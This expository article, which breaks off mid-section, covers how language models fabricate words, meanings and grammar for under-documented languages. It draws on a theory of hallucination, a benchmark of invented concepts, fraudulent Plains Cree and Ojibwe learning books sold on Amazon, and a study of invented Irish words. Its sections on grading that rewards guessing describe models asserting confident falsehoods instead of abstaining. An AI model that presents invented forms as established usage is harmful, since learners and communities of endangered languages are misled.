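# Fabricated vocabulary and grammar in language models' accounts of under-documented languages, and how such errors are detected

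## What a fabricated claim about a language is, and why models make them

A large language model is a program that learns from a large body of text how texts continue, and it answers questions by producing a continuation. People ask these models about languages, such as what the word for "river" is, how a noun forms its plural, or whether a language has articles. The training text contains the answer many times for English or Spanish, but may contain it once or not at all for a language with few written records. Models then often give words, meanings and rules that no speaker or source supports. Such answers have appeared in language-learning books on sale, translations, dictionary entries and encyclopedia articles.

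Researchers usually call such errors "hallucinations", but they use the word in several senses. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to keep it for wrong answers that a model gives without any sign of doubt. They audited papers with the word in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. The meaning of "confabulation" also varies. Kim and colleagues apply it to confident errors that no rewording of the question corrects, while *Synthetic Fluency* (2025) uses "good confabulations" for invented Irish words that obey the rules of the language. A fabricated claim is a word, meaning or grammatical rule that a model asserts and that no attested source supports. This category is narrower than hallucination or confabulation, and easier to check.

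### Terms

An under-documented language has few published descriptions, dictionaries or texts, however many people speak it. A low-resource language has little digital text or annotated data for training models, though linguists may have described it well, for example in a detailed printed grammar.

The other terms are easiest to show with an imaginary language, Tolmic, in which *neka* means "river" and *nekaru* means "rivers". A morpheme is the smallest part of a word that carries meaning or grammatical function. *Nekaru* has two, the stem *neka* and the plural ending *-ru*. A word pair is a word and the meaning claimed for it, such as *neka*, "river". A gloss is a short label for a word or morpheme, such as PL for the plural *-ru*. Linguists often print example sentences with a gloss under each morpheme and a free translation below, a layout called interlinear glossed text. In *I play of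 the cello*, Nakai, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gloss the French *Je joue du violoncelle* as "1SG play.1SG of.DEF cello", where 1SG stands for the first person singular and DEF for the definite article.

A form is attested when a source records it and that source can be traced to speakers or documented texts. For example, *neka* is attested if a fieldworker recorded a speaker using it. Reference data are the dictionaries, grammars, databases and texts used to check a claim. They include reference grammars, which are book-length descriptions of a language's structure, usually based on fieldwork. A reference grammar of Tolmic would describe *-ru* in its chapter on nouns. A morphological analyser is a rule-based program that accepts or rejects a word form and splits it into stem and endings. Given *nekaru*, it returns *neka* plus plural.

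A closed-book answer relies only on what the model learned in training, as when a learner asks "What is the Tolmic for river?" without supplying a dictionary page. The majority baseline is the score from always giving the most common answer. If 80 of the 100 languages in a test lack articles, answering "no articles" every time scores 80%, so a model that scores 75% has done worse than the baseline. Reaffirmation is when a model confirms its own earlier claim, for example by answering "yes" when the learner asks whether the Tolmic word it gave is correct.

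### Four kinds of error

| Kind of error | Claim about Tolmic | Why it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent form | "River" is *dorvik* | No speaker uses *dorvik* |
| Real form, wrong meaning | *Neka* means "mountain" | *Neka* means "river" |
| Real stem, impossible ending | *Nekael* means "rivers" | *-el* marks the past tense and attaches only to verbs |
| Rule or word class that the language lacks | The article *ha* stands before a noun | Tolmic has no articles |

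These errors call for different checks. A list of Tolmic words without definitions is enough to flag *dorvik* as suspect, but not *neka*, "mountain", because the form is real. An analyser rejects *nekael* but, like the word list, can't be used to check what *neka* means. Checking the claim about articles requires a grammar, or a database built from grammars.

### Supported, contradicted, not found

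A source supports a claim when it records the same thing, and contradicts the claim when it records something incompatible. A dictionary that defines *neka* as "river" supports a model's claim that the word means "river" and contradicts a claim that it means "mountain". If the model gives the word *dorvik* and the dictionary has no entry for it, the verdict is "not found", because the model may have made up the word or the dictionary may be incomplete.

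For English, a term's absence from a large enough collection of text is close to proof that it does not exist. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up English technical terms and event names, and counted one as non-existent only if it had no match in a corpus of 3.4 billion documents. Even so, when they had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up 2,260 of these inventions with web search, it flagged 104 (4.6%) as existing. A Tolmic dictionary might hold three thousand entries from a handful of speakers in one village, and leave out most plant names, most insults and the vocabulary of the next valley. The less complete the dictionary, the more real words it lacks, which matters a good deal for Moklen and Gitksan. A word's absence from the dictionary is therefore a reason to ask a speaker, but does not establish that the claim is false.

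A word can also be missing from the record because nobody has needed it yet. In the wug test, designed for children, a child is shown a creature called a *wug*, then two of them, and completes the sentence "Now there are two ...". The child cannot have met the right answer, *wugs*, before, but it follows from how English forms plurals. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) ran a version with 30 invented nouns on ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Grok 3, BERT, DeepSeek and Mistral, and found human-like accuracy overall. The models did better in English and Spanish than in Catalan and Greek. Pantelidou and colleagues attribute this to the size of the speaker communities, and hence of the training data, although the complexity of the four grammars predicts the same ranking except for the order of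 Catalan and Greek.

A model can produce a correct form that no source attests. This becomes a problem when the model presents the form as established usage. Suppose Tolmic builds compounds freely and a model offers *nekatam*, "river-sleeper", as a possible new word for "houseboat". This is a proposal that speakers may adopt or reject. If the model instead says that *nekatam* is the Tolmic word for "houseboat", it is making a claim about what people say, and that claim is false if nobody uses the word, even if the word follows the language's rules.

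### Few examples of each word

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known theoretical account of why models assert falsehoods. The account is based on the difference between patterns and arbitrary facts. Spelling follows patterns, and models seldom misspell, but birthdays are arbitrary. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

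Their proof begins with a yes-or-no question: is this string a valid output? Anyone can turn a language model into a classifier for that question by counting a string as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where E is the set of plausible errors. The researchers then imagine a test in which half the strings are valid and half are random errors. With V for the set of valid strings and m for the classifier's rate of mistakes, the model's own rate of generating errors satisfies

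err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the model and the training data in the total probability they give to strings above the threshold. Ordinary pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, pushes δ towards zero. Where each question has few valid answers and very many wrong ones, |V|/|E| is also small, which leaves 2m. A model that cannot tell true from false on some subject will therefore generate falsehoods about it, even if its training text contained no mistakes. Kalai and colleagues derive a more concrete bound for arbitrary facts. The error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

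Word meanings, like birthdays, seem to be mostly arbitrary facts. Nothing in the sound of *neka* indicates that it means "river", so a model can learn the meaning only if the pair appears in its training data, preferably often. The plural ending is a pattern that a model could learn from a modest number of nouns. This suggests that models will get stems and meanings wrong before they get common endings wrong, and that they will use invented stems with correct grammar.

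The theorem does not give an error rate for a small language, though. It assumes that the answers are independent, whereas compounds and derived words share stems. It also subtracts a correction of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. This correction is 0.12 at a million examples, but at ten thousand it is 0.90, which leaves almost nothing of the bound.

*Do Rule-Based Tools Help LLMs Translate Endangered Uralic Languages in the Prompt* (2026) gives more direct evidence that missing word knowledge causes such errors. In its translation experiment with four endangered languages of Russia, the most common fault without aids was a translation unrelated to the original. This happened in 39 of 68 outputs in Komi-Zyrian, 48 in Moksha, 54 in Erzya and 42 in Udmurt. With dictionary entries and morphological analyses in the prompt, the counts fell to 10, 21 and 24 in the first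 three languages. In Udmurt, whose dictionary has no English side, the count was still 41, so grammatical analysis without English meanings hardly helped. Most of the remaining errors involved individual words, such as choosing the wrong gloss from a dictionary entry.

### Pieces that fit together too easily

Models generate text one token at a time, drawing each token from a fixed vocabulary of pieces of text. A common English word is often a single token, while a Tolmic word would probably be split into several, such as *ne*, *ka* and *ru*. Any token can follow any other, so a model can produce *dorvik*. Only the probabilities it has learned make that unlikely, and for a rare language those are based on little text.

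Iwamoto and Kanayama (2024), in *LLM Neologism*, traced how a model invents a word byte by byte. The standard encoding uses three bytes for a Japanese character and covers more than 100,000 Chinese characters, including Japanese kanji. Llama 2 had whole tokens for only 701 of these and had to build the rest from individual bytes. The words 保険 ("insurance") and 保証 ("guarantee") share their first character and occur in similar contexts. A model writing "insurance" produces the first character and two bytes of the second, and should finish with the byte BA. If BC, the last byte of "guarantee", has a higher probability, the model produces a character found in neither word, and so a word that does not exist.

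Iwamoto and Kanayama then searched for such words in 3,187 responses to prompts chosen to provoke them. They found one in the output of Elyza, a Japanese adaptation of Llama 2, where "acoustics" had merged with "sound range". On the web they found others in Japanese, Chinese and Korean, and linked Japanese cases to GPT and Llama 2 models. Three models with many more Japanese characters in their vocabularies produced none. The effect is rare and arises between two frequent words in well-resourced languages, so it cannot be the main source of invented Tolmic. But it shows that a model can assemble a non-word from parts of real ones, and they note that this can happen in any language when a model builds words from smaller tokens.

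### Patterns from other languages

When a model has little evidence about a language, its most likely continuation may come from another language. Nakai and colleagues tested for this effect with 5,583 sentence pairs in seven languages. In each pair, one sentence uses the language's native pattern and the other uses a pattern carried over word for word from another language. For example, one French pair contains *Je joue du violoncelle* and the unacceptable *Je joue le violoncelle*, which copies English "I play the cello". The researchers scored each sentence by taking its log-probability, subtracting the log-probability its words would have from frequency alone, and dividing the result by the sentence's length. Models trained mainly on English separated native from borrowed patterns less reliably in German, Swedish, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese than in English.

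The researchers added a control in Japanese because English might simply be easier to judge. In Japanese, the models often had more trouble rejecting patterns taken from English than patterns taken from other languages. Model size made little difference across the 39 models. All seven languages in the study have plenty of text, and the study scored ready-made sentences, not sentences the models wrote. It is reasonable to guess that the same pull toward English leads a model to give Tolmic an article, but this experiment does not test that.

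The donor can also be a language other than English. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, describes models that recognised a word of Ilocano, a language of the Philippines, but gave it the meaning it has in a related, more dominant language. This is the same kind of error as *neka*, "mountain", a real form given a wrong meaning. It was not the most frequent failure in the benchmark.

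### Rewards for answering

A model could reply "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues explain why it often guesses instead. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave "I don't know" no credit and one gave partial credit. A model with a 5% chance of guessing a Tolmic word right would average 0.05 points by guessing and zero by abstaining, so developers who tune models to such scores encourage guessing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward models that developers train on those ratings learn the same preference.

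As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t at one half, a wrong answer loses a full point, and the 5% guess has an expected score of −0.90. Guessing then raises the expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

It is unclear how much of the problem such a change would fix. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the analysis names both missing knowledge and the incentive to answer as causes, but does not separate the two empirically. The distinction matters in practice for an under-documented language, because missing knowledge calls for more data, while the incentive to answer calls for different grading. Sources also disagree about whether fabrication can be avoided. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of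 the paper, says it can, because models are able to abstain. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) treats it as a by-product of the principles that let models generalise. The wug test lends some support to the second view, because the skill that produces *wugs* will also put a correct plural ending on the invented noun *dorvik*. But a model could form that plural without claiming that the noun exists.

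### How models respond to things that do not exist

Jung and Gonen built the largest controlled test of this behaviour, with 62,411 invented concepts. They made technical terms by splicing words together and putting the results into existing phrases, so that "enteric" and "macromolecule" gave "entermolecule" and "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". They made names of events, works and places by recombining parts of real names. They then asked models whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it arose, and counted any answer that treated the concept as real as a hallucination. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers, after a check on 120 responses showed that it agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

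Six models answered questions on the full set: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Mistral 7B. On average, they were wrong 16.2% of the time when asked whether a term existed and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. Error rates over all questions ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 to 73.3% for Gemma 3. Among the 23 models in the study, larger and newer ones were not reliably better. On a subset of about a thousand terms, Gemini 3.6 Flash wrongly accepted 6.3% as existing but supplied meanings for 41.6%. Llama 3.3 70B supplied meanings for 50.9%, compared with 26.4% for the 8B Llama model.

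"What does *dorvik* mean?" assumes that *dorvik* is a word, and "What is the Tolmic for houseboat?" assumes that Tolmic has a word for houseboat. The benchmark covers only questions of the first kind, and only in English. Jung and Gonen found that web search often helps commercial models abstain, but they expect it to help less in other languages, where a search may find too little even about things that exist.

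The study's comparison with real concepts makes the test relevant to thinly recorded languages. The study put the same questions to eight models about rare concepts, with at most 15 matches in the corpus, and common ones, with at least 500. Across 64 combinations of model, question and concept type, the rate of abstention on invented concepts correlated strongly with the rate on rare concepts (0.777) and weakly with the rate on common ones (0.306). Models treated invented concepts much like real ones that rarely appear in the corpus. A high abstention rate was no clear sign that a model could tell invented concepts from real ones, because the models that abstained most often on inventions tended to abstain more often on real concepts too. More plausible inventions tended to draw more false answers, with a correlation of about 0.2 between a concept's probability under a language model and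 the share of responses that treated it as real.

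## Plains Cree: wrong word lists sold as learning books

By October 2024 Amazon was selling a series of language books with near-identical covers and titles such as *The Most Frequently Used Plains Cree Adjectives*. The series covered Plains Cree, an Indigenous language of Saskatchewan and Alberta, and the related Algonquian languages Ojibwe and Blackfoot. The books cost 45 to 65 Canadian dollars each, according to *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book*, a report by APTN News, Canada's Indigenous broadcaster. The adjectives book appeared under the name Thomas Bear, whose biography described a distinguished Plains Cree expert who gave workshops and seminars. APTN found no trace of such a person outside Amazon and no registration for the ISBNs, the numbers that identify published books.

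One of the people who noticed was Laurie McLeod-Shabogesic, who coordinates work on Anishinaabemowin, the Ojibwe language, for the Anishinabek Nation in Ontario. McLeod-Shabogesic collects books on the language and ordered *The Most Frequently Used Ojibwe Verbs*, by "Noah Whitecloud". The layout was attractive, but the book was "riddled with inaccurate translations", McLeod-Shabogesic told Becking for *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern*. Across the books, the invented author was always described as a lifelong teacher and language advocate, but the name and home community changed with the language. Becking lists Inuktitut and Yurok among the other languages affected.

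APTN showed the sample text of the Cree adjectives book to Kevin Lewis, a Plains Cree instructor from the Ministikwan Lake Cree Nation. Within seconds, Lewis saw that most of the words were mistranslated or made up. The book translated *nikan* as "all", but it means "in the front". Lewis did not recognise *âkayâs* or *kostaw*. The Cree text also had capital letters, which the standard spelling that instructors teach does not use. Lewis had also never heard of Thomas Bear, which was suspicious because Plains Cree instructors are a small group who have met for years and know who is publishing.

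After APTN contacted Amazon, the company removed the adjectives book and several other titles, but a handful of similar books stayed on sale. The Ojibwe series had become "currently unavailable" after complaints on social media, then returned under new listings. Amazon told APTN that when it finds books that break its guidelines, it takes steps such as removing them and suspending publishers' accounts. Its publishing rules require authors to disclose AI-generated text, images and translations, but not text they wrote themselves and then improved with AI. This requirement applies whether or not a book's word lists are accurate. The trade in AI-written books has continued. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*, describes a study of books of all kinds that found thousands of self-published titles on Amazon that were at least 50% AI-generated.

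### Fifteen entries

The most detailed examination of the Cree material is Arppe's *AI*, a technical report from October 2024. Antti Arppe works at the Alberta Language Technology Laboratory, which helped build an online Plains Cree dictionary. The report covers eight verbs and seven nouns from the pages that should list the most frequent words of each kind. Two of the "verbs", *nitawi* and *miyo*, are preverbs, which attach to the front of a verb and normally can't stand alone.

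| Entry | Meaning in the book | Correction by Arppe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *aya* | have | "have", but also "be located"; the stem varies with the object | Largely right |
| *pimpahtâ* | come | run | Near |
| *nitawi* | go | "go" only as a preverb | Near |
| *miyo* | do | good, well (preverb) | Wrong |
| *itêw* | be | s/he speaks to someone | Wrong |
| *kiteyimiht* | know | Perhaps a corruption of *kiskêyihtam*, "s/he knows something" | Wrong |
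| *mîcisow* | get | s/he has a meal | Wrong |
| *niteh* | want | my heart | Wrong |
| *amisk* | time | beaver | Wrong |
| *nâpêw* | man | man | Right |
| *pimâcihôwin* | way | journey, way of living | Near |
| *nêhiyawak* | people | Cree people | Near |
| *êkwa* | thing | and | Wrong |
| *mêstakâs* | sir | Misspelt diminutive of *mêstakay*, "strand of hair" | Wrong |
| *pimâtisiwin* | life | life | Right |

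Eight of the fifteen entries are wrong, but six of those eight forms are real Cree words or parts of words, so a spellchecker would miss most of the errors. GiellaLT's *Plains Cree documentation* describes a spellchecker built on an analyser with about 16,500 stems, two thirds of them verbs. The spellchecker should accept *amisk*, *itêw*, *êkwa* and *mîcisow*, because they are correctly spelt. Only *kiteyimiht* and *mêstakâs* are malformed. The second should be *mêscakâs*, because a *t* in a Cree noun becomes *c* in the diminutive, as in *ōtēnaw*, "city", and *ōcēnās*, "town".

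Readers can check much of this table against *Cree* (Okimāsis, 2018), a free university textbook. It lists *miyo-* as a preverb meaning "well", "good" or "nice", as in *nimiyo-atoskān*, "I work well", and *nitawi-* as "go and do something", as in *nitawi-mīcisok*, "Go and eat!" It gives *pimipahtā* as "run" and *mīciso* as "eat", and uses *ēkwa* for "and". The Cree for "something" is *kīkway*, which Arppe says the learning book should have used instead of *êkwa*. The textbook gives the preverb *nōhtē-* for "want to", and Arppe suspects that *niteh* may be a garbled version of it.

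Arppe was lenient with some entries. The best verb entry, *aya*, "have", needs a different stem depending on what one has. In Okimāsis's textbook the verb *ayā* means "be located", so a beginner who looked up the ordinary form *nitayān* would find "I am (somewhere)", not "I have". The entry *pimpahtâ* counts as near because running and coming are both movement. But the bare stem of a Cree verb is also the command to one person, so a parent who used this entry to call a child over would be telling the child to run, using a form that is missing a syllable.

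Somebody seems to have made the lists by taking a frequency list of English and asking for a Cree word to match each item. The English meanings include "have", "do", "be", "know", "get", "go", "come" and "want", which are among the most common verbs in English, and "time", "way", "people" and "thing", which are among its most common nouns. "Sir" ranks sixth among the nouns, although Arppe doubts that Cree has a word for it. If so, the books would be wrong about which Cree words are frequent even if every translation were correct. For example, "beaver" would come first only because "time" is common in English.

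### Sentences with English grammar

A single Cree verb can express what takes several words in English. Okimāsis gives the example *nika-kakwē-māci-nēhiyawān*, "I will try to begin speaking Cree". *Ni-* and the final *-n* mean "I", *ka-* marks the future, *kakwē-* means "try to", *māci-* means "begin", and the remaining stem means "speak Cree". Linguists call such languages polysynthetic. Lewis told APTN that Cree has "word sentences".

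The book's example sentences mostly don't follow this system. For "I have a man" it gives *Niya aya nâpêw*, a word-for-word copy of the English in which *niya* is the pronoun "I", *aya* is supposed to mean "have", and *nâpêw* is "man". Arppe corrects the first two words to the single word *nitayâwâw*. Cree does have the pronoun *niya*, but as Okimāsis explains, speakers use it with a verb only for emphasis, because the verb already marks the person. The book's *aya* lacks this obligatory marking.

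Other sentences do mark person on the verb, but in contradictory ways. Okimāsis sets out the forms for "cry":

| Cree | English |
|---|---|
| *nimāton* | I cry |
| *kimāton* | you cry |
| *mātow* | s/he cries |

Plains Cree verbs mark "I" with *ni-* before the stem and *-n* after it, and "s/he" with *-w* and no prefix. The book gives *Nimîcisow* for "I get", which combines the "I" prefix with the "s/he" ending. The correct form, *nimîcison*, means "I eat". *Niwîcihew*, which the book translates as "he helps", also joins *ni-* to a third-person ending. The book's *Nimiyomâcihoyân*, "I am doing well", resembles a real verb, found in the textbook as *kika-miyomahcihon*, "you will feel better". But it joins the *ni-* of an ordinary statement to *-yân*, which belongs to a different set of forms that begin with *ē-* and never take *ni-*.

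The third kind of error concerns the object. Cree nouns are grammatically animate or inanimate, and the choice of verb depends on the class of the thing acted on. English has one verb "eat", where Cree has three:

| Verb stem | Use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *mīciso* | No object | *nimīcison*, "I eat" |
| *mīci* | Inanimate object | *nimīcin wiyās*, "I eat meat" |
| *mow* | Animate object | *nimowāw kinosēw*, "I eat fish" |

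Okimāsis marks *nimīcison wiyās*, which gives the first verb the object "meat", as impossible. The book's sentence *Nimîcisow niso maskihkiy*, supposedly "I get two medicines", has the same mistake. Changing the ending would not make it grammatical, because *mîciso* cannot take an object. Arppe's most charitable reading is "I eat two medicines", which would need the inanimate verb and a plural noun, *nimîcin niso maskihkiya*, and would still be unidiomatic. The animate class also explains *nitayâwâw*, where "I have" ends in *-âw*, like the verb for eating fish, because a man is animate.

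The book's sentence for "Go to school", *Nitawi kiskinohamâkosiwin*, uses the preverb *nitawi* as if it were a complete verb. *Nitawi* should be part of a verb, as in *ê-kî-nitawi-kâh-kîmôci-kotiskâwêyâhk*, where it comes after the past marker *kî-* and before the rest of the verb. This example is on the front page of *itwêwina*, the dictionary from Arppe's laboratory, ALTLab. For going to a place, Okimāsis uses the verb *itohtē* and adds a location ending to the noun. The book's sentence lacks that ending too.

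A few of the words and phrases are correct. *Kîspin* means "if", *kîkway* means "something", and *oma wâskahikan* means "this house", though one long vowel is unmarked. Arppe therefore thought the sentences had some connection with Cree, but their word order and much of their structure are English.

The Cree book gets endings wrong as well as meanings, although a model that learns patterns more easily than arbitrary facts should get the endings right. The number of Cree forms may be part of the reason. The textbook's tables list nine persons, each verb class has its own endings, and the endings also differ between statements, commands and subordinate clauses. A person or model learning from a small body of text may rarely see a particular combination, while a single plural ending appears often.

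### A word class that Cree lacks

The title *The Most Frequently Used Plains Cree Adjectives* implies that Cree has adjectives. An angry reviewer on Amazon wrote that it "really doesn't", and Lewis said that adjectives "don't fully exist" in the language. To say that someone is small, Cree speakers use a verb, *apisīsisiw* ("s/he is small"), which has the same *-w* ending as *mātow* ("s/he cries").

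Published descriptions agree. The page *parts of speech*, in an online grammar of Plains Cree, divides the vocabulary into nouns, verbs, particles and pronouns. The more detailed codes used in the accompanying dictionary cover several kinds of verb and particle but include none for adjectives. Stassen's *Predicative Adjectives*, part of a database of grammatical features called the World Atlas of Language Structures, lists Plains Cree under "Verbal encoding", citing a 1981 work by Wolfart and Carroll. This means the word for "small" in a sentence like "the dog is small" behaves as a verb. Okimāsis likewise puts colour terms in the chapters on verbs.

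Lewis's "fully" allows for some Cree elements that attach directly to a noun and describe it, such as *kihci-* in *kihci-oyākan*, "a large dish". Okimāsis calls them prenouns, and the online grammar defines a prenoun as a particle that must attach to a noun. An honest author could fill a useful book with these and with descriptive verbs, and might even put "adjectives" on the cover to help English-speaking beginners, so the title alone does not prove fraud. The contents are harder to excuse, because the book translates *nikan*, "in the front", as "all".

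A series that gives every language a volume of verbs, a volume of nouns and a volume of adjectives would produce this error automatically. Arppe found similar works for Kannada, Sanskrit and even Norn, the extinct Scandinavian language of Orkney and Shetland. Chatbots apparently don't prevent the error, since ChatGPT supplied ten "common adjectives" when Arppe asked for them. Asking for adjectives presupposes that the language has them, much as asking "What does *dorvik* mean?" presupposes that *dorvik* is a word.

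### Evidence that a model wrote the books

The case for AI authorship is circumstantial. APTN ran the introduction to the adjectives book through three AI detectors, and all three rated it 100% AI-generated, though APTN warned that such tools can be wrong. Even a correct result would apply only to the introduction, and someone could have produced the word list another way. David Gerhard, head of computer science at the University of Manitoba, pointed to the false author profile and the made-up ISBN. These are good evidence that the seller was dishonest, but they don't directly show how the seller got the text.

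Arppe's argument rests on the resemblance between the book's errors and ChatGPT's. The laboratory at first feared that someone had scraped its dictionary and text collection and recombined the contents, but the entries did not look like that. Arppe then put similar requests to the free version of ChatGPT, which the report identifies as 4o mini, and got the same mixture of real words, Cree-looking strings and wrong meanings. The match is suggestive but not exact. ChatGPT translated *mîcisow* as "to eat" in its list of verbs, which is close to correct, while the book has "get". A scrambled word list or a poor translation program might also have paired *amisk* with "time". A language model is still the most likely source, because it would also explain the invented forms, the English word order and the ease of producing the series in so many languages. But nobody in these accounts identified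 the seller or the program. Arppe's queries date from October 2024, so they don't show how the models of 2026 handle Cree.

The evidence that the entries are wrong is stronger than the evidence about who or what wrote them, but it too has weaknesses. Arppe marked the report "Work in Progress" and hoped that Arok Wolvengrey, the compiler of a major Cree dictionary, would verify it. Arppe also wrote it to get the books taken down and to show that they were "entirely fraudulent", which is slightly overstated, since the report counts some entries as correct or nearly correct. According to the report, sample pages for Plains Cree were available only for the adjectives book, yet the entries it analyses are verbs and nouns, and Arppe does not explain where they came from. Fifteen entries from the first pages are also too few to give an error rate for a whole book or for the series. They do show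 that somebody offered learners a list that gave the Cree word for "beaver" as the word for "time". Lewis, working separately and using the adjectives sample, found the same mixture of mistranslated and unrecognisable words.

### What learners and teachers lose

Plains Cree is reasonably well documented, though it has little digital text compared with English. The *itwêwina* dictionary, which Arppe's laboratory made with First Nations University and the Maskwacîs schools, includes recordings of speakers. Okimāsis's textbook comes with free audio lessons. A beginner who knew of these could find out in under a minute that *amisk* does not mean "time". The buyers most at risk don't know where to look, and they were paying 45 dollars or more for books worse than the free material.

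McLeod-Shabogesic worried that new learners may become "hurt and discouraged as they try to use what they have 'learned'", and will then have to unlearn it. Canada's residential and day schools punished Indigenous children for speaking their languages. McLeod-Shabogesic connected the trauma of those schools with the languages' present danger of extinction and, given that history, called selling false versions of the words for profit "cruel and unconscionable". McLeod-Shabogesic also feared lasting damage to the languages, since learners can spread errors by repeating them.

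Lewis saw "a lot of people that really want to learn their languages" and thought it a shame that somebody had made money from that. Many of these people live in cities and towns, away from the communities where the languages are spoken, and Lewis wanted more teaching programmes, including online ones, to reach them. The books also create unpaid work for teachers. McLeod-Shabogesic reported the Ojibwe book to Amazon and warned other people about it, and Arppe spent time documenting errors that any competent editor would have caught.

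These accounts describe experienced people's fears for beginners. They don't include a beginner who learned from one of the books, and they give no sales figures. When APTN looked, the Cree adjectives book had three reviews, all calling it a scam, so at least some readers had recognised the problem.

Becking recommends spotting AI-written resources by looking for sudden changes of tone, too many buzzwords, missing citations and leftover placeholders such as "Insert information here". These signs may expose a careless introduction, but a neat two-column list can have none of them and still give *êkwa* as "thing". Checking the author and the ISBN is more useful and requires no Cree. That check would have exposed Thomas Bear, but it would miss a word list that a real teacher had copied from a model in good faith.

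## Irish: invented words that obey the rules of the language

The Cree books show that invented words can reach learners, but not how often models invent them. Invented words are easier to count in Irish, which has large dictionaries, an official written standard and a constantly updated national terminology database, tearma.ie. If a model uses a word that is missing from all the reference works, it has probably invented it. Irish is also a low-resource language, so models have fairly little of it to learn from. In RTÉ's *Ní thuigim* (November 2025), researchers who test models on Irish point out that countries of similar size, such as Bulgaria, have more digital resources for their languages.

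*Synthetic Fluency* (2025), by Sheila Castilho and colleagues at Dublin City University, counted invented words in Irish translations by GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. The models translated three English texts: news articles about wind turbines and Arm computer processors, and a TED talk about synthetic life. At the time, ChatGPT switched users from GPT-4o to GPT-4o mini after 50 messages in three hours, so people could get the weaker model without choosing it.

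| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Invented verbs | 6 | 4 |
| Invented nouns | 15 | 48 |
| All invented words | 21 | 52 |
| Per 1,000 tokens | 0.86 | 2.14 |
| Followed Irish word-formation rules | 15 (71%) | 21 (40%) |

The researchers chose technical texts because a pilot with general news had produced no invented words. In their conclusion, they write more cautiously that general texts produced fewer.

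A reader of the translations would meet invented words more often than the rates suggest. The study leaves out the adverbs and adjectives that the models invented, and it seems to count each invented form only once, although GPT-4o mini used *gaothchumhachta*, its word for "turbine", nine times. The token counts also look too high. The texts average 107 tokens per sentence (about 24,000 tokens in 225 sentences), and the TED talk alone has 13,605 tokens, which would take about an hour and a half to say if they were words. If these are really counts of characters, the rates per thousand words are several times higher than reported.

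### Four verbs

Two features of Irish spelling help in reading the invented verbs. Lenition softens the first consonant of a word and marks the past tense, among other things. Writers show it by adding *h*, so *s* becomes *sh*. Irish also divides vowels into broad (*a*, *o*, *u*) and slender (*e*, *i*), and a verb ending must match the class of the stem's last vowel.

| Invented verb | English source | Parts |
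|---|---|---|
| *shraitheamar* | "we sequenced" | *sraith*, "series", with lenition for the past tense + *-eamar*, "we" in the past |
| *códálann* | "code (for)" | *cód*, "code" + *-ál-* + *-ann*, present tense |
| *tendeann* | "tends" | English *tend* + *-eann*, present tense |
| *aknowimid* | "you know" | Apparently English *acknowledge*, cut short + *-imid*, "we" in the present |

GPT-4o produced the first three words, and all of them follow the rules of Irish. *Shraitheamar* has the right lenition and the right slender ending, but it is built on *sraith*, which is a noun. The extra syllable in *códálann* seems to come from verbs like *tástáil*, "to test", whose present tense is *tastálann*. GPT-4o mini used *códann*, without the extra syllable, when translating the same English sentence. *Tendeann* keeps the English spelling of "tend" and adds the ending that suits its slender *e*. Irish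 has no single verb meaning "tends to", so a translator would have to rephrase the sentence.

GPT-4o mini produced *aknowimid*, which breaks several rules of Irish. It contains a *k*, which the Irish alphabet lacks, and it adds a slender ending after a broad vowel. The ending also means "we", while the English has "you". The human translation is *tá a fhios agat*, literally "its knowledge is at you".

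The well-formed verbs are invented words with correct grammar, whereas the Cree book often had wrong endings as well as invented words.

### Six kinds of noun

Castilho and colleagues sort the invented nouns into six patterns. The last column counts the well-formed examples they list for each model.

| Pattern | Example | English source | How it is built | GPT-4o / mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compound | *gaothmhoill* | "windmill" | *gaoth*, "wind" + *moill*, "delay" | 1 / 5 |
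| "Lazy Gaelicisation" | *blaide* | "blades" | English word respelt, though Irish has *lanna* | 3 / 4 |
| "Good confabulation" | *fótamhicreagraf* | "photomicrograph" | *fóta-*, "photo-" + *micreagraf*, "micrograph" | 3 / 0 |
| Code-switching | *fanaithe* | "fans" | English *fan* + Irish plural ending | 0 / 3 |
| Prefix | *tríphéirí* | "triplets" | *trí*, "three" + *péirí*, "pairs" | 0 / 3 |
| Suffix | *géineomaí* | "genome" | Altered form of *géanóm*, "genome" + *-aí*, often used for people's jobs | 4 / 3 |

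*Gaothmhoill* is typical of the compounds from GPT-4o mini. The first half is correct, and the second is a real but irrelevant word, here one that looks like English "mill". The lenition of *moill* to *mhoill* is also correct. GPT-4o mini also translated "bending moments", an engineering term for forces that bend a structure, as *laigeas*, a well-formed noun that fits none of the patterns. It looks Irish but contains no meaningful part.

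### Deciding that a word does not exist

The study does not report how the researchers decided that a word was invented, how many people judged each word, or how often those people agreed. The researchers compare the output with human translations, refer to tearma.ie and the dictionary site teanglann.ie, and thank a professor for help.

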